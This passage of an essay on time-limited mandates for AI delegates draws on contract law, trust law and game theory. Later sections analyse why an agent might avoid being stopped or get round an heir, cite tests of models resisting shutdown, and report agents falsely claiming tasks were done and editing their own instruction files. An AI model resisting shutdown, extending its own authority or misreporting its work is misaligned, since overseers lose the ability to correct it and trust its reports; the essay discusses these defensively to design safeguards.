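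If nobody accepts, a fixed final date would put Victor at risk, while an open-ended exception could leave the agent in charge for years. The better choice is probably to keep the three functions running and alert more and more people, ending with whichever public body is responsible for vulnerable adults. This gives up strict expiry for those functions, which is tolerable because they leave the agent little discretion and because each day without an answer brings an in-person visit to Victor closer.

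When an agent's mandate ends, a simpler controller can often keep infrastructure running. For example, an agent that adjusts the pumps in a flood-prone basement could hand over to a float switch, which turns the pumps on when the water rises. The switch would waste some electricity, but it exercises no discretion, so nobody would need to renew its authority. The agent should finish or safely reverse any operation in progress before it hands over, because a half-open valve may be worse than one that is fully open or fully closed.

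These arrangements are easy to get wrong, so whoever grants the mandate should rehearse them. At each renewal, Victor's daughter could suspend the agent for an afternoon, with a nurse in the house, and check whether the agency receives the list, the carers still arrive and the pharmacy accepts an order from someone else.

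## Protecting commitments that must outlast a term

Some promises are worth making only if the person making them can't drop them later. This is the strongest argument against expiry, because every renewal date is a chance for somebody to end an arrangement that others depend on.

Anna and Paul are in their seventies. Their son Leo is 40, has a severe learning disability and may need care for another 30 years. A small care provider has offered him a flat. It would have to adapt the flat first, and its staff would spend months learning to understand Leo, who speaks only a few words. Anna and Paul can afford this. Their AI delegate already pays Leo's carers, checks their visits against the rota and complains when one doesn't come, and they want it to continue after they die. But their executor could renew its authority only for a few months at a time. The decision would then pass to their nephew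 Martin, who will manage Leo's money and inherit whatever is left. The provider is reluctant to adapt the flat because Martin might move Leo out a year later.

### The power to bind oneself

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how people can gain by giving up the freedom to change their minds. In his example, a buyer thinks a house is worth $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The seller won't believe him if he just says he will pay no more, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than the house is worth to him, and a seller who knows about the bet has to take his offer or lose the sale. He could also send an agent whose instructions nobody can change in time.

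An AI delegate could be that agent, but an expiry date would weaken it. A seller who knows that the delegate's instructions expire on Friday can wait until Saturday and deal with someone more flexible. The loss is fairly minor because such tactics mostly move money from one side to the other.

Anna and Paul need a promise, which gives the other side something to rely on. Schelling's example is the legal "right" of companies to be sued. A company that couldn't be sued would struggle to borrow money or sign contracts, because nobody could hold it to its word. A court can't hold an AI delegate to its word either, so the provider has to ask who will answer for the delegate's promises and for how long.

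A later decision-maker may abandon a good plan even if she is competent and wants the same things as the person who made it. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, describe a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If people believed that the government would never build dams there, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the best thing to do, so they build, and the government builds the dams. Similarly, the prospect of a patent encourages people to invent, but once an invention exists, everyone else would be better off if the government refused to protect it.

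A simplified version of their mathematics shows where the plan breaks down. Let *π* be the later decision, *x* what people do beforehand because they expect it, and *S*(*x*, *π*) how well things turn out. Someone who can commit to *π* in advance counts two effects:

d*S*/d*π* = ∂*S*/∂*π* + (∂*S*/∂*x*)(d*x*/d*π*).

The second term is the effect of the expected decision on earlier behaviour. By the time the later decision-maker chooses, *x* has already happened, so she considers only the first term. The two choices generally differ unless expectations don't affect *x* or the change in *x* doesn't matter.

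In Leo's case, *x* is the provider's work on the flat. Once the work is finished, Martin might be able to get the same care for less by threatening to leave, even if he cares only about Leo. The provider can foresee this, so it may never adapt the flat.

A binding plan can still allow for changes. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that prescribe the same action in all circumstances from rules that prescribe different actions in different circumstances. Anna and Paul could commit to paying the provider unless inspectors find serious failings or Leo's doctor says he needs a different kind of care. This is much safer than an unconditional promise, but they have to think of the important exceptions in advance.

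### When a partner has already invested

Suppose that, before Ruth died, a solar firm had offered to put panels on her warehouses and sell her the electricity for 30 years. In today's money, the panels would cost the firm $300,000 and save Ruth $400,000 on electricity from the grid. If she paid $350,000 over the contract, each side would gain $50,000.

Once the panels are on the roof, the firm could get only $60,000 by removing and selling them. Suppose that whoever renews Ruth's arrangements can then reopen the price, and that both sides bargain equally well. They would split $340,000, the $400,000 saving minus the $60,000 resale value. The firm would get $60,000 plus half of that $340,000, or $230,000 in total, and so lose $70,000 on the project. If it expects this, it will not install the panels, and both sides will lose the gain they could have shared. Economists call this the hold-up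 problem.

Companies seem to choose longer contracts to avoid this problem. Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, studied 277 contracts between coal suppliers and American electricity companies and found that the two sides made longer commitments when investments useful only in their relationship mattered more. This pattern alone doesn't prove that one causes the other, because companies choose their investments and contracts together. Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, gives better evidence of cause, using a 1990 clean air law that affected how electricity companies bought coal. Kacker compared changes across companies and found that less relationship-specific investment led to shorter contracts.

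American wind power shows what happens when investors can't predict a renewal. Since 1992, a federal tax credit has paid wind farms for each unit of electricity they produce in their first ten years. Congress repeatedly set a final date by which new farms had to be finished to qualify. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration, it let the credit expire three times between 1999 and 2004, and each time restored it retroactively several months later. EC&M's *Blowing It* gives the capacity that developers installed in those years:

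| Year | Status of the credit | New wind capacity, in megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Lapsed | 43 |
| 2001 | In force | About 1,700 |
| 2002 | Lapsed | 410 |
| 2003 | In force | About 1,700 |
| 2004 | Lapsed | 480 |

Some of this swing was only a change in timing, as developers rushed to finish before each deadline. The pattern returned in 2013, when new capacity fell by 92 per cent, according to RMI, an energy research organisation. Barradale (2010), in *Impact of public policy uncertainty on renewable energy investment*, argues that developers who expect Congress to restore a credit have good reason to wait for it, so the slumps don't prove that wind power needed the credit to survive. But Barradale notes that expanding and shrinking the industry is expensive, and that the repeated short renewals discouraged long-term investment. Chen also observes that short policy windows push investors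 towards near-term incentives when they should be planning further ahead.

Farms that had already qualified kept their credits, so the damage came from uncertainty about new projects. Protecting Ruth's existing contracts would likewise not be enough. A firm considering a second set of panels would want to know, well before the end date, whether anyone would have authority to sign for them.

### How likely renewal has to be

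People also keep promises because they want the other side to keep dealing with them. The repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory, shows how much this motive depends on the chance of renewal. Each year, Steward (acting for Ruth) and the solar firm each cooperate or cheat, for example by paying late or neglecting the panels. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose that once either side cheats, both cheat every year after that.

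Let *δ* be the weight that each side gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Cooperating for ever is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), while cheating now is worth 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperation therefore holds if

3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*δ*, so *δ* must be at least 0.5.

Next year matters less than this year for two reasons. Money that arrives later is worth less, by a yearly discount factor of 0.9, and Steward's mandate may end before next year. If the chance of renewal is *q* and both sides get nothing more if renewal is refused, then *δ* = 0.9*q*. Cooperation requires 0.9*q* ≥ 0.5, so *q* must be at least about 0.56.

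That threshold assumes that each side trusts the other to start by cooperating. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) also describes a stricter test, under which cooperating must still be worthwhile for someone who thinks the other side is as likely to cheat from the start as to cooperate until cheated. With these payoffs, *δ* must then be at least 0.6, and the chance of renewal at least 0.67. More generally, a side should cooperate only if it thinks the other will cooperate with a probability of at least (1 − *δ*)/(3*δ* − 1).

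| Chance of renewal each year | Weight on next year | Confidence needed that the other side will cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.45 | Cooperation can't last |
| 60 per cent | 0.54 | 74 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 0.72 | 24 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 0.855 | 9 per cent |

If Ruth forgets one renewal in five, as in the earlier model, cooperation is still possible but needs more trust than if she rarely forgets. Reminders and grace periods would therefore help the solar firm as well as Ruth.

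In theory, a known final date is worse for cooperation than an uncertain renewal. In the last year, neither side has anything to lose by cheating, so both cheat. Cooperating in the year before then can't earn any reward, so both cheat in that year too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. An expiry date doesn't have this effect if renewal is likely, but it does in the final term of a mandate that can't be renewed again, such as an executor's last three months before he distributes an estate.

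In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó tested the theory on 390 students, who played for money on computers and never played two games with the same partner. In one version, a roll of a four-sided die after each round gave the game a three-in-four chance of continuing, so games lasted four rounds on average. In another, every game lasted exactly four rounds.

| Share of players who cooperated | Random ending | Fixed ending |
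|---|---|---|
| First round | 46.2 per cent | 34.6 per cent |
| Fourth round | 34.6 per cent | 10.6 per cent |

These figures leave out each student's first three games, when they were still learning. With the fixed ending, about a third of players still began by cooperating, although the theory predicts no cooperation from the start. But they learned to cheat over time, and cooperation across all rounds fell from 32 per cent in the first game to 21 per cent in the tenth. Cooperation with the random ending showed no such decline.

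Later experiments mostly confirm that people cooperate more when the future matters more, but many don't cooperate even when the theory allows it. Dal Bó and Fréchette combined data on 2,415 people from 15 papers. By the seventh game, 49 per cent of players cooperated in the first round if the payoffs could sustain cooperation, compared with 14 per cent if they couldn't. A mandate that passes the 0.56 test may therefore still fail to produce cooperation about half the time. Dal Bó's result on fixed and random endings has also had mixed support. One experiment found more trust with random endings, but in another, random endings didn't increase groups' contributions to a shared fund. Even so, cooperation usually collapses near a fixed end.

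Software agents might behave differently because they can respond almost at once. Martinez-Martinez and Normann describe continuous-time experiments, in which players can change their move at any moment. A player who cheats gains for only an instant before the other side retaliates, so a final date does less harm to cooperation.

The model fits yearly payments and maintenance much better than it fits the solar firm's first $300,000 or the work on Leo's flat. A side that has to invest almost everything at the start has little left to withhold when the other side cheats. Those investments need protection that doesn't depend on either side's wish to continue.

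### Keeping the obligation when the discretion ends

Ruth's contract with the solar firm would bind Ruth, and Steward would only carry it out. If Steward's mandate ended in the fourth year, the price, the payment dates and the firm's right to keep its panels on the roof could remain in force. Steward would lose its discretion, such as its freedom to accept a late repair or agree to a change in the price. An accountant or another program could pay the bills without that freedom.

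Ruth's death wouldn't normally cancel the contract either, since her estate has to meet her debts and most of her contracts. The main exception is contracts that depend on a particular person's work. But her executor will probably distribute the estate long before the 30 years are over. The firm could register a lease of the roof, which would normally bind later owners of the warehouses. It could also require Ruth to sell the warehouses only to buyers who take over the duty to buy the electricity.

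Separating obligations from discretion works less well for Leo. Anna and Paul could leave his money to a human trustee with a legal duty to pay the provider, so that Martin couldn't keep it. But paying is the easy part of the delegate's job. The delegate also notices that a carer always leaves early or that Leo has stopped going out, and decides whether to complain. A contract can require somebody to visit Leo every month, but it can't ensure that the visitor notices what the delegate would have.

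The law also lets some powers survive the death of the person who granted them, if they protect somebody else's interest. Lawyers traditionally call this a power coupled with an interest. In the leading American case, *Hunt v. Rousmanier* (1823), Rousmanier borrowed money from Hunt and, as security, gave him a power of attorney to sell Rousmanier's shares in two ships. Rousmanier died before repaying the loan. The Supreme Court held that the power ended when he died, because Hunt had only a right to the proceeds of a sale and no interest in the ships. If Rousmanier had transferred the shares to Hunt as security, Hunt could have sold them in his own name.

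The Restatement (Third) of Agency gives lenders more protection. It recognises a "power given as security", which can protect a right to payment and ordinarily survives its creator's death. Ruth could therefore give the solar firm the power, until the contract ends, to collect its monthly bill from the account that receives her rents.

Steward could not have such a power for itself, because it owns nothing and nobody owes it anything. Courts should also reject any argument by Fernhill that its subscription fees give it an interest in keeping Steward running, just as they generally reject an ordinary agent's claim to an interest in future commission. Otherwise any supplier could make its delegate irrevocable by charging for it.

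A power to collect fees would protect Leo's provider from Martin, but also from justified complaints. The power should therefore cover only fees for care that an independent visitor has confirmed, and it should end if Leo moves for one of the reasons his parents listed.

### Longer terms, notice and security

A contract can last as long as the project it pays for, even if each mandate to manage the contract lasts only a year. Ruth's solar contract runs for 30 years because that is the life of the panels, which has no bearing on how long anyone should trust Steward unsupervised.

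Leo's care has no such natural length, so a rolling contract would suit it better. The contract could start with five years to run, and each January a living person could add another year. If that person refused, the provider would still have four years' funding and time to find another tenant for the flat. The delegate's own mandate could still expire every year. Anna and Paul could also stagger the renewals so that Martin couldn't end everything with one refusal. One person would decide about Leo's money in January, and another about his medical appointments in July. However, having more deadlines would make it more likely that someone misses one.

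Security can solve much of the hold-up problem. Ruth's contract could let her successors cancel by paying $300,000 in the first year, falling by $10,000 a year. Cancelling after 12 years would cost $180,000. If they cancelled at the start, the firm would recover its whole investment, so nobody could push it into accepting $230,000. A mortgage on the warehouses would protect the firm if Ruth's successors couldn't pay.

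Schelling suggests dividing a large bargain into small ones, so that each side can test the other before risking more. The firm could put $100,000 of panels on one warehouse and wait two years before starting on the next. Leo can't move into a flat in stages, but his parents could pay for the adaptations themselves, which would leave the provider with much less to lose.

| Protection | Leo's care | The 30-year solar contract | What is still lost |
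|---|---|---|---|
| The obligation continues after the discretion expires | Secures the money but not the delegate's judgment | Works well if later owners must take it over | Someone who remembers why the terms were chosen |
| The other side holds a power as security | Secures fees, but needs a check on the quality of care | Works well for monthly bills | Some leverage over a partner who performs badly |
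| The term matches the project or rolls forward | Gives the provider several years' warning | Works well, since panels have a limited life | Certainty about the years after the warning period |
| Notice, cancellation payments and smaller steps | Protects the provider but can't replace carers whom Leo knows | Covers most of the firm's investment | Anything that money can't replace |

The solar firm loses little under these arrangements. It may pay more for lawyers and have to explain the contract to a new agent every few years. Leo could lose much more, because Anna and Paul might have spent ten years teaching their delegate what his gestures mean, and no contract can require Martin to value that knowledge.

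However, a delegate that nobody could end would not be a good answer, because Anna and Paul can't know what care will be available in 2050 or whether Fernhill will still run the delegate properly. They would do better to choose a renewer who doesn't inherit from Leo, and to give an advocacy group the right to object in court if that person lets the delegate lapse without arranging an adequate replacement. They still wouldn't have the certainty they wanted, but a human guardian couldn't have offered it either.

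### Protecting a delegate from sudden recall

Some delegates are useful because they can make decisions that the principal dislikes. Jump Crypto's *Token Delegation with Lock-Ups* (2022) describes a dispute in MakerDAO, a blockchain lending system whose founder, Rune Christensen, had delegated the votes of almost all his tokens. Christensen opposed a proposal for a new body to oversee lending. During the two-week vote on it, he moved his votes from delegates who had voted yes or abstained to others who voted no. Within three days of the result, he had moved some back to delegates who had voted yes.

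The existing rules allowed Christensen to do this. But other members could no longer assume that his delegates were independent, which matters if a large holder delegates partly to reassure them. The venture capital firm a16z wants its delegates to vote independently, according to its *open sourcing our token delegate program*. Its standard contract guarantees them a minimum term unless they materially fail in their duties. Jump Crypto thinks such contracts are too expensive to enforce and easy for a powerful holder to abuse, so it proposes building the protection into the software.

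Under that proposal, a holder who wants the votes back gives notice and waits out a fixed lock-up period, unless the delegate agrees to release them sooner. In an emergency, the holder can take them back alone, but only by destroying a share of the tokens. The parties choose that share in advance, and it could be as high as 100 per cent. This loss is meant to stop holders from calling every unwelcome vote an emergency.

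An AI delegate might need similar protection if Ruth owned a warehouse with a partner and both had agreed to let Steward divide the repair bills. Neither partner should be able to replace Steward the night before it decides against them. But the emergency penalty is dangerous when the delegate is an AI agent, because a principal might hesitate to stop one that is malfunctioning. Jump Crypto mentions another possibility, in which holders can withdraw their tokens from a delegate at once but don't receive them until the lock-up period has passed. Ruth could likewise stop Steward immediately, but neither she nor a replacement she chose could make the decision until the notice period was over. If the decision was urgent, a neutral person could make it.

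A locked delegation can still expire, as long as the lock ends no later than the mandate. The lock protects the delegate from a sudden decision during a term, but it need not guarantee the delegate another term.

AI agents might also make commitments to each other that people can't. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games between programs that can read each other's code. A program can cooperate if the other program is identical to itself and cheat otherwise. Two copies will then cooperate even if they play only once, because changing either program would end the cooperation. Real AI agents are harder to read than these short programs, and a supplier could change the model the next day. Each agent would therefore need to check when the other's authority ends and whether the code it read is still running.

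Stronger commitments would also create problems. Schelling imagined a society in which anyone could make an absolutely binding offer by saying "cross my heart". Whoever spoke first would win, and if two offers crossed in the post, both sides would be stuck. Steward might commit to a rent of at least $5,000 a month just as a tenant's agent commits to paying no more than $4,500, even though Ruth and the tenant would both have accepted $4,750. If both commitments expire on Friday, they can negotiate again on Saturday.

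## Preventing agents and their owners from getting round expiry

The solar contract and Leo's care can outlast a mandate because the people affected agreed that they should. Others will want the mandate itself to continue without renewal, for reasons that are harder to defend. Renewals take owners' time and lose suppliers some customers, and an agent built to pursue a goal can't pursue it once it has stopped. There is no expiry rule for AI agents to evade yet, but American families have spent decades avoiding an older time limit, and two law professors have measured how much money moved.

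### How trust money escaped a time limit

A family whose state kept the rule against perpetuities could, without moving, place its trust under the law of a state that had dropped it. Lawyers usually advised the family to name the second state's law in the trust document, appoint a bank there as trustee and give that bank custody of the money.

Dukeminier and Krier thought hard data on the popularity of such trusts would be difficult to get, since private trusts make no public filings. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005), in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds*, used the yearly reports that banks and trust companies send to federal regulators. They compared the change in trust assets in states that dropped the rule with the change over the same years in states that kept it, using data from 1985 to 2003. This method controls for lasting differences between states and for national swings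 such as a fall in the stock market.

Dropping the rule raised a state's reported trust assets by about $6 billion, or roughly 20 per cent, and its average trust account by about $200,000. Seventeen states had dropped it, which implies that about $100 billion had moved, a tenth of all the trust assets in the reports. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that total is wide, from $11 billion to $200 billion, and the data don't distinguish between existing trusts that moved and new trusts that families set up out of state. Bank mergers could also have shifted money between states on paper, but they distort average account size less, and that rose too. When Sitkoff and Schanzenbach allowed for each state's own growth trend, the effect on assets fell to about $4 billion but remained statistically significant.

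Families seem to have wanted the tax savings more than the perpetual trust. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2006) found in *Perpetuities or Taxes?* that, before the federal tax exemption of 1986, states gained no extra trust business by dropping the rule against perpetuities. After the exemption, states that dropped the rule gained business if they also left the income of out-of-state trusts untaxed, while those that taxed it had no observable increase.

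A state that doesn't tax these trusts earns no direct revenue from them, but its banks earn fees, which Sitkoff and Schanzenbach estimate may total as much as $1 billion a year. Banking associations therefore lobbied for the change. According to the official summary of Delaware's 1995 bill, states without the rule had "a competitive advantage over Delaware", and eight more states followed between 1997 and 2000. Kraning writes in *Trust the Process* that South Dakota, which dropped the rule in 1983, has since become the centre of the trust business and attracts billionaires and foreign elites.

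### How owners could defeat an expiry rule

Suppose Ruth's state passed a law that ended an AI delegate's mandate when its principal died, and in any case after a year unless a living person renewed it. If Ruth had moved her warehouses into a company and the company had appointed Steward, the principal would be the company, which would never die. The yearly renewal would still apply, but a company can act through other companies, and an officer with nothing at stake may sign the renewal each year without checking it.

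The law would therefore have to tie a company's mandate to a living person. In a family company, whoever controls it would sign each renewal personally, and their death would end the mandate as if they owned the buildings directly. A large company often has no controlling person, so its named officer would have to sign instead.

Fernhill could also write into its standard terms that every mandate renews for another year unless the customer objects. Mandates would then renew every year without anyone deciding that they should. To prevent this, an expiry law would have to state that silence, continued payment and consent given years in advance do not count as renewal. It would also have to treat a new mandate for the same work as a renewal of the old one. Otherwise, Fernhill could issue a new mandate each January.

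The third weakness is the one trust lawyers used. Fernhill could base itself in a state with no expiry law and make that state's law govern its contracts. This would be easier than moving a trust, because the customer would not need a new bank. Fernhill would also have a stronger motive, because it would profit as soon as a customer forgot to cancel, whereas dropping the rule against perpetuities often first benefits the great-great-grandchildren of the person who sets up the trust.

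That profit could let suppliers whose mandates never expire drive out the others. In the study of replaced bank cards, inattentive customers brought in about $187 for every $100 that attentive ones would have paid. On those figures, such a supplier could cut its prices by a fifth and still earn about $150 for every $100 earned by a rival with strict renewals. Tenants and contractors might also prefer to deal with an agent whose authority will not lapse next spring, as the solar firm would.

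Agents without expiry dates would accumulate even if they had no commercial advantage. Suppose that owners start 100 agents with expiry dates and 100 without them every year, and that a tenth of the owners in each group die or lose interest each year. If expiry promptly removes the unwanted agents, about 960 agents with expiry dates will be running after 30 years. All 3,000 agents without expiry dates will still be running, and about 2,040 of them will be acting for someone who is dead or no longer interested. Those 2,040 would be just over half of all the agents in operation. The real share would be lower, because many agents would stop when a bank account closed.

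A state can limit this by enforcing expiry where the property is. Ruth's warehouses can't leave her state, so its land registry could refuse to record a lease signed under an expired mandate, whichever law Fernhill's contract named. Expiry is harder to enforce on her shares, since she could move them to a broker in a more lenient state. Similarly, trusts became easy to move once family wealth consisted mostly of shares and bonds instead of land.

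A rule can still be useful if some owners escape it, depending on which owners do. The largest trusts seem to have been the most likely to move. In Illinois, the average account grew from $1.4 million to nearly $2.5 million within two years of the state dropping the rule. If AI mandates followed the same pattern, expiry would do little to stop very rich owners from building up wealth through agents that outlive them. It would work much better against forgotten agents, because an owner who has forgotten her agent won't look for a lenient state.

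### Why an agent might avoid being stopped

An agent can have a reason to avoid being stopped even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is considering an action. The robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure how much the human would value the action. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to allow the action or switch the robot off.

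Suppose Steward is considering a five-year lease. From what it knows of Ruth, there is an 80 per cent chance that the lease is worth +10 to her and a 20 per cent chance that it is worth −20, perhaps because she was planning to sell the building. If Steward signs without asking, the expected value is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.

If Ruth is alive and understands the lease, she will allow it when it is good and block it when it is bad. Proposing it to her is worth

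0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Steward therefore does better by leaving her in control, because her answer depends on something Steward doesn't know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such an agent never loses by deferring to a human who always chooses correctly, and that it gains whenever it thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

Now suppose that Ruth has died, but Steward still judges everything by what she would have wanted. Her brother Daniel blocks the lease whenever it is bad, but he would rather sell the building, so he also blocks it in half of the cases where Ruth would have wanted it. Deferring to him is worth

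0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 4,

which is no better than signing without asking. An agent loyal only to Ruth gains nothing by letting Daniel decide, and a small change in the numbers would give it a reason to get round him.

| Chance that Ruth would have wanted the lease | Sign without asking | Defer to Ruth | Defer to Daniel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent | 1 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 80 per cent | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 90 per cent | 7 | 9 | 4.5 |
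| 100 per cent | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The lower rows show a problem for anyone selling AI delegates. A supplier will want its agent to predict the customer's wishes as accurately as possible, but the surer the agent is of those wishes, the more it loses by deferring to the customer's heir. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. A delegate loyal to Ruth would treat Daniel in much the same way, even though his judgment may be sound and he now has the right to manage the buildings.

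People who renew authority carelessly also weaken an agent's incentive to defer to them. If Ruth approved everything, proposing the lease to her would be worth 4, the same as not asking. If she caught only 13.6 per cent of bad leases, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, asking her would be worth about 4.5.

The paper also models a human who errs more often when less is at stake. She allows an action of value *U* with probability

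1/(1 + e^(−*U*/*β*)),

where a larger *β* means more mistakes. With *β* = 10, deferring to her about the lease is worth about 5.4. With *β* = 20, it is worth about 3.9, slightly less than signing without asking.

Making the agent less sure of itself would restore its reason to defer, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that an agent that is too uncertain is too inefficient to be useful. Such an agent would also ask Ruth so many questions that she might stop reading them.

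A better solution is for Steward's instructions to say that, after Ruth's death, its job is to serve the estate as the executor lawfully directs, whatever it predicts Ruth would have wanted. Then, if Daniel refuses a lease, Steward has no reason to treat the refusal as an error. The instructions should also put stopping on the end date ahead of finishing any task, and give no credit for anything Steward achieves after that date without authority.

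In tests in 2025 and 2026, some AI models interfered with a shutdown mechanism. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports that models did this to finish a task, and Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that they did it to protect another model. The results depended heavily on the model, the instructions and the setting. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the resistance disappeared when the instructions clearly put shutdown first, though the researchers did not claim that such wording would always work. Clear instructions are therefore worth writing, but the bank and the broker still need to cut off Steward's credentials when its mandate ends.

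### What elections show about renewal

Renewal can also improve an agent's conduct during the term. Elected officials are a useful comparison because they also need approval to stay in office. American states provide a natural test, since some governors can run again and others have reached a term limit.

Besley and Case (1995), in *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?*, studied governors from 1950 to 1986 and found that taxes and spending changed when a Democratic governor could not run again. When they added later years, the effect of term limits gradually faded. Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, offer an explanation. In the early years, most governors who could not run again were in their only term. Many states later allowed a second term, so more of the governors at their limit had already won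 re-election once. Voters had removed some of the worst governors by then, which hid the effect of losing the incentive to try hard.

Alt and colleagues separated the two effects by studying states that moved from a one-term to a two-term limit. Among first-term governors, those who could run again had spending and taxes about 4 to 5 per cent lower than those who couldn't, and economic growth nearly 0.7 percentage points higher. These differences measure the discipline that comes from wanting another term. Among governors who couldn't run again, those in their second term had spending and taxes about 3 to 4 per cent lower than those in their first, which reflects voters' selection of better governors and the governors' greater experience. Voters may not always want lower taxes and spending, so the growth figure is better evidence that discipline helped.

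A simple version of their model shows how the two effects combine. Suppose 60 per cent of delegates are competent. Competent delegates always succeed if they make a full effort and succeed 70 per cent of the time if they don't, while the rest never succeed. The principal renews only those that succeed.

| | No further renewal possible | Further renewal possible |
|---|---|---|
| First term | 42 per cent succeed | 60 per cent succeed |
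| After one renewal | 70 per cent succeed | 100 per cent succeed |

The last figure is unrealistic because the model assumes that one success proves competence and that competent delegates stay competent. But the table still helps show what would carry over to AI. Steward doesn't get lazy, but Fernhill decides how much to spend on testing and maintaining it, and the prospect of renewal gives Fernhill a reason to spend more. Selection works even if neither of them responds to incentives, since Ruth can replace a bad delegate. Selection fails if Fernhill changes the model behind Steward after Ruth has judged the old one, which is a good reason for her mandate to suspend the riskiest powers when the model changes.

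The danger is that an agent learns to please the person who renews it. *How Elections Matter* (List and Sturm, 2006) found this behaviour in governors' environmental policies. Once governors could no longer run again, they pursued less environmentally friendly policies in states with many committed environmentalists and much greener ones in states with few. Some had evidently been setting aside their own views to win votes, and they did this much less when their support was so overwhelming that they didn't need the extra votes.

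Judges may do something similar. Huber and Gordon studied 22,095 criminal cases in Pennsylvania and found that elected judges gave harsher sentences as re-election approached, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. In *Accountability and Coercion* (2004), they argue that voters know little about most cases and are more likely to notice a sentence that is too light than one that is too harsh. Dippel and Poyker later examined ten states and found the same pattern in Pennsylvania, but not in every state.

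Ruth's view of Steward would be just as uneven. She would notice a high repair bill in March, but not a gutter that Steward had left blocked to keep the bill low. Steward wouldn't need to plan this. If Fernhill kept the versions of its agent that customers renewed most often, it could end up selling agents that are good at getting renewed, whether or not they keep up with repairs.

More frequent renewals may make this worse. Cipullo, Franzoni and Klarin (2025), in *Fiscal Policy and Politicians' Term Length*, studied states that moved governors from two-year to four-year terms between 1937 and 2008. The longer terms reduced state spending and revenue by about 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of GDP. This seems to conflict with the finding that governors who can run again spend less. Perhaps the prospect of an election encourages restraint, but an election every two years encourages spending that voters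 will notice quickly. If so, Ruth's reviews should be far enough apart for the results of cheap repairs to become visible, or should include some of Steward's decisions from a year or two earlier.

### A safeguard for each incentive

| Who gains by getting round expiry | What they might do | Safeguard | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | Put a company in her place, or use a lenient state's law | Require a living person's signature, and enforce the date where the property is | Shares and other assets that are easy to move |
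| The supplier | Treat silence as renewal | Count only a fresh decision, recorded outside the supplier's systems | Persuasive reminders |
| An agent rewarded for renewals | Neglect whatever the renewer can't see | Take evidence from outside the agent and inspect old decisions | Harm that takes many years to appear |
| An agent loyal to a dead principal | Make lasting commitments before an heir takes over | Limit late irreversible acts | Delays to deals that everyone wants |
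| An agent that can reach its own settings | Extend its own authority | Keep the end date and renewal key where the agent can't change them | Theft of the renewer's own key |

Renewers need outside evidence because an agent's report of its own work can be false. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break AI agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own virtual machines. In several cases, an agent reported completing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. One agent said it had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. The setup ignored some of the software's security advice, and the researchers were looking for failures instead of measuring how often they happen. Still, a renewer who relied on such a report could extend an agent's authority because of work it never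 did.

Before Ruth renews, her accountant should therefore check a few facts that Steward can't influence, such as whether the roof is dry and the tenants are content. He should choose which facts to check after the term has ended, and vary them each time. If Steward or Fernhill knew in advance which buildings he would visit, they could repair only those.

The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested could also edit the files containing their own instructions. An agent could ignore or change an end date in such a file, so the bank, the broker or another independent party has to store Steward's end date. The sample mandate's ban on self-renewal should also cover indirect routes, such as changing who counts as the renewer or how Fernhill contacts her.

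Irreversible acts late in a term need a different kind of limit. If Steward's instructions still measured success by Ruth's wishes, it would have most reason to sign long leases just before Daniel took over. Ruth could set a total for the whole term, such as $60,000, for commitments that continue beyond its end. Hurrying would not let Steward commit more, whereas a ban on new leases in the last 30 days would only move the rush to the day before the ban began. If Steward used up the total in February, the accountant would have reason to ask why.

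For the final month, the mandate could let a lease take effect only after a living person has had ten days to object. Urgent repairs would need an exception with a low spending limit. The delay would annoy some tenants, and Ruth might occasionally lose one, but she can find another tenant more easily than Daniel can get out of a bad lease.

All these rules depend on other people refusing to deal with an agent whose mandate has ended. They will check more carefully if they bear the loss from failing to check. A law could provide that a lease signed after expiry doesn't bind the owner if the tenant could easily have looked up the expiry date. This would be fair only if looking it up were quick and free. The record should be in an independent registry rather than on Fernhill's status page, because Fernhill loses a customer when the mandate ends.

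The registry would need to record the agent's identity, its powers, their end dates, and the living person who last renewed them. It shouldn't show all of this to everyone, because a burglar might infer from a lapsed mandate that the owner is dead or in hospital. A tenant could enter a proposed lease and learn only whether the agent has authority to agree to it. Shapira and colleagues note that the US standards agency NIST made agent identity and authorisation priorities in February 2026, which could eventually give registries a common way to recognise an agent. This would not prevent a lenient state from running a registry that accepts renewals from anyone, so banks and land registries would have to decide which registries to trust.

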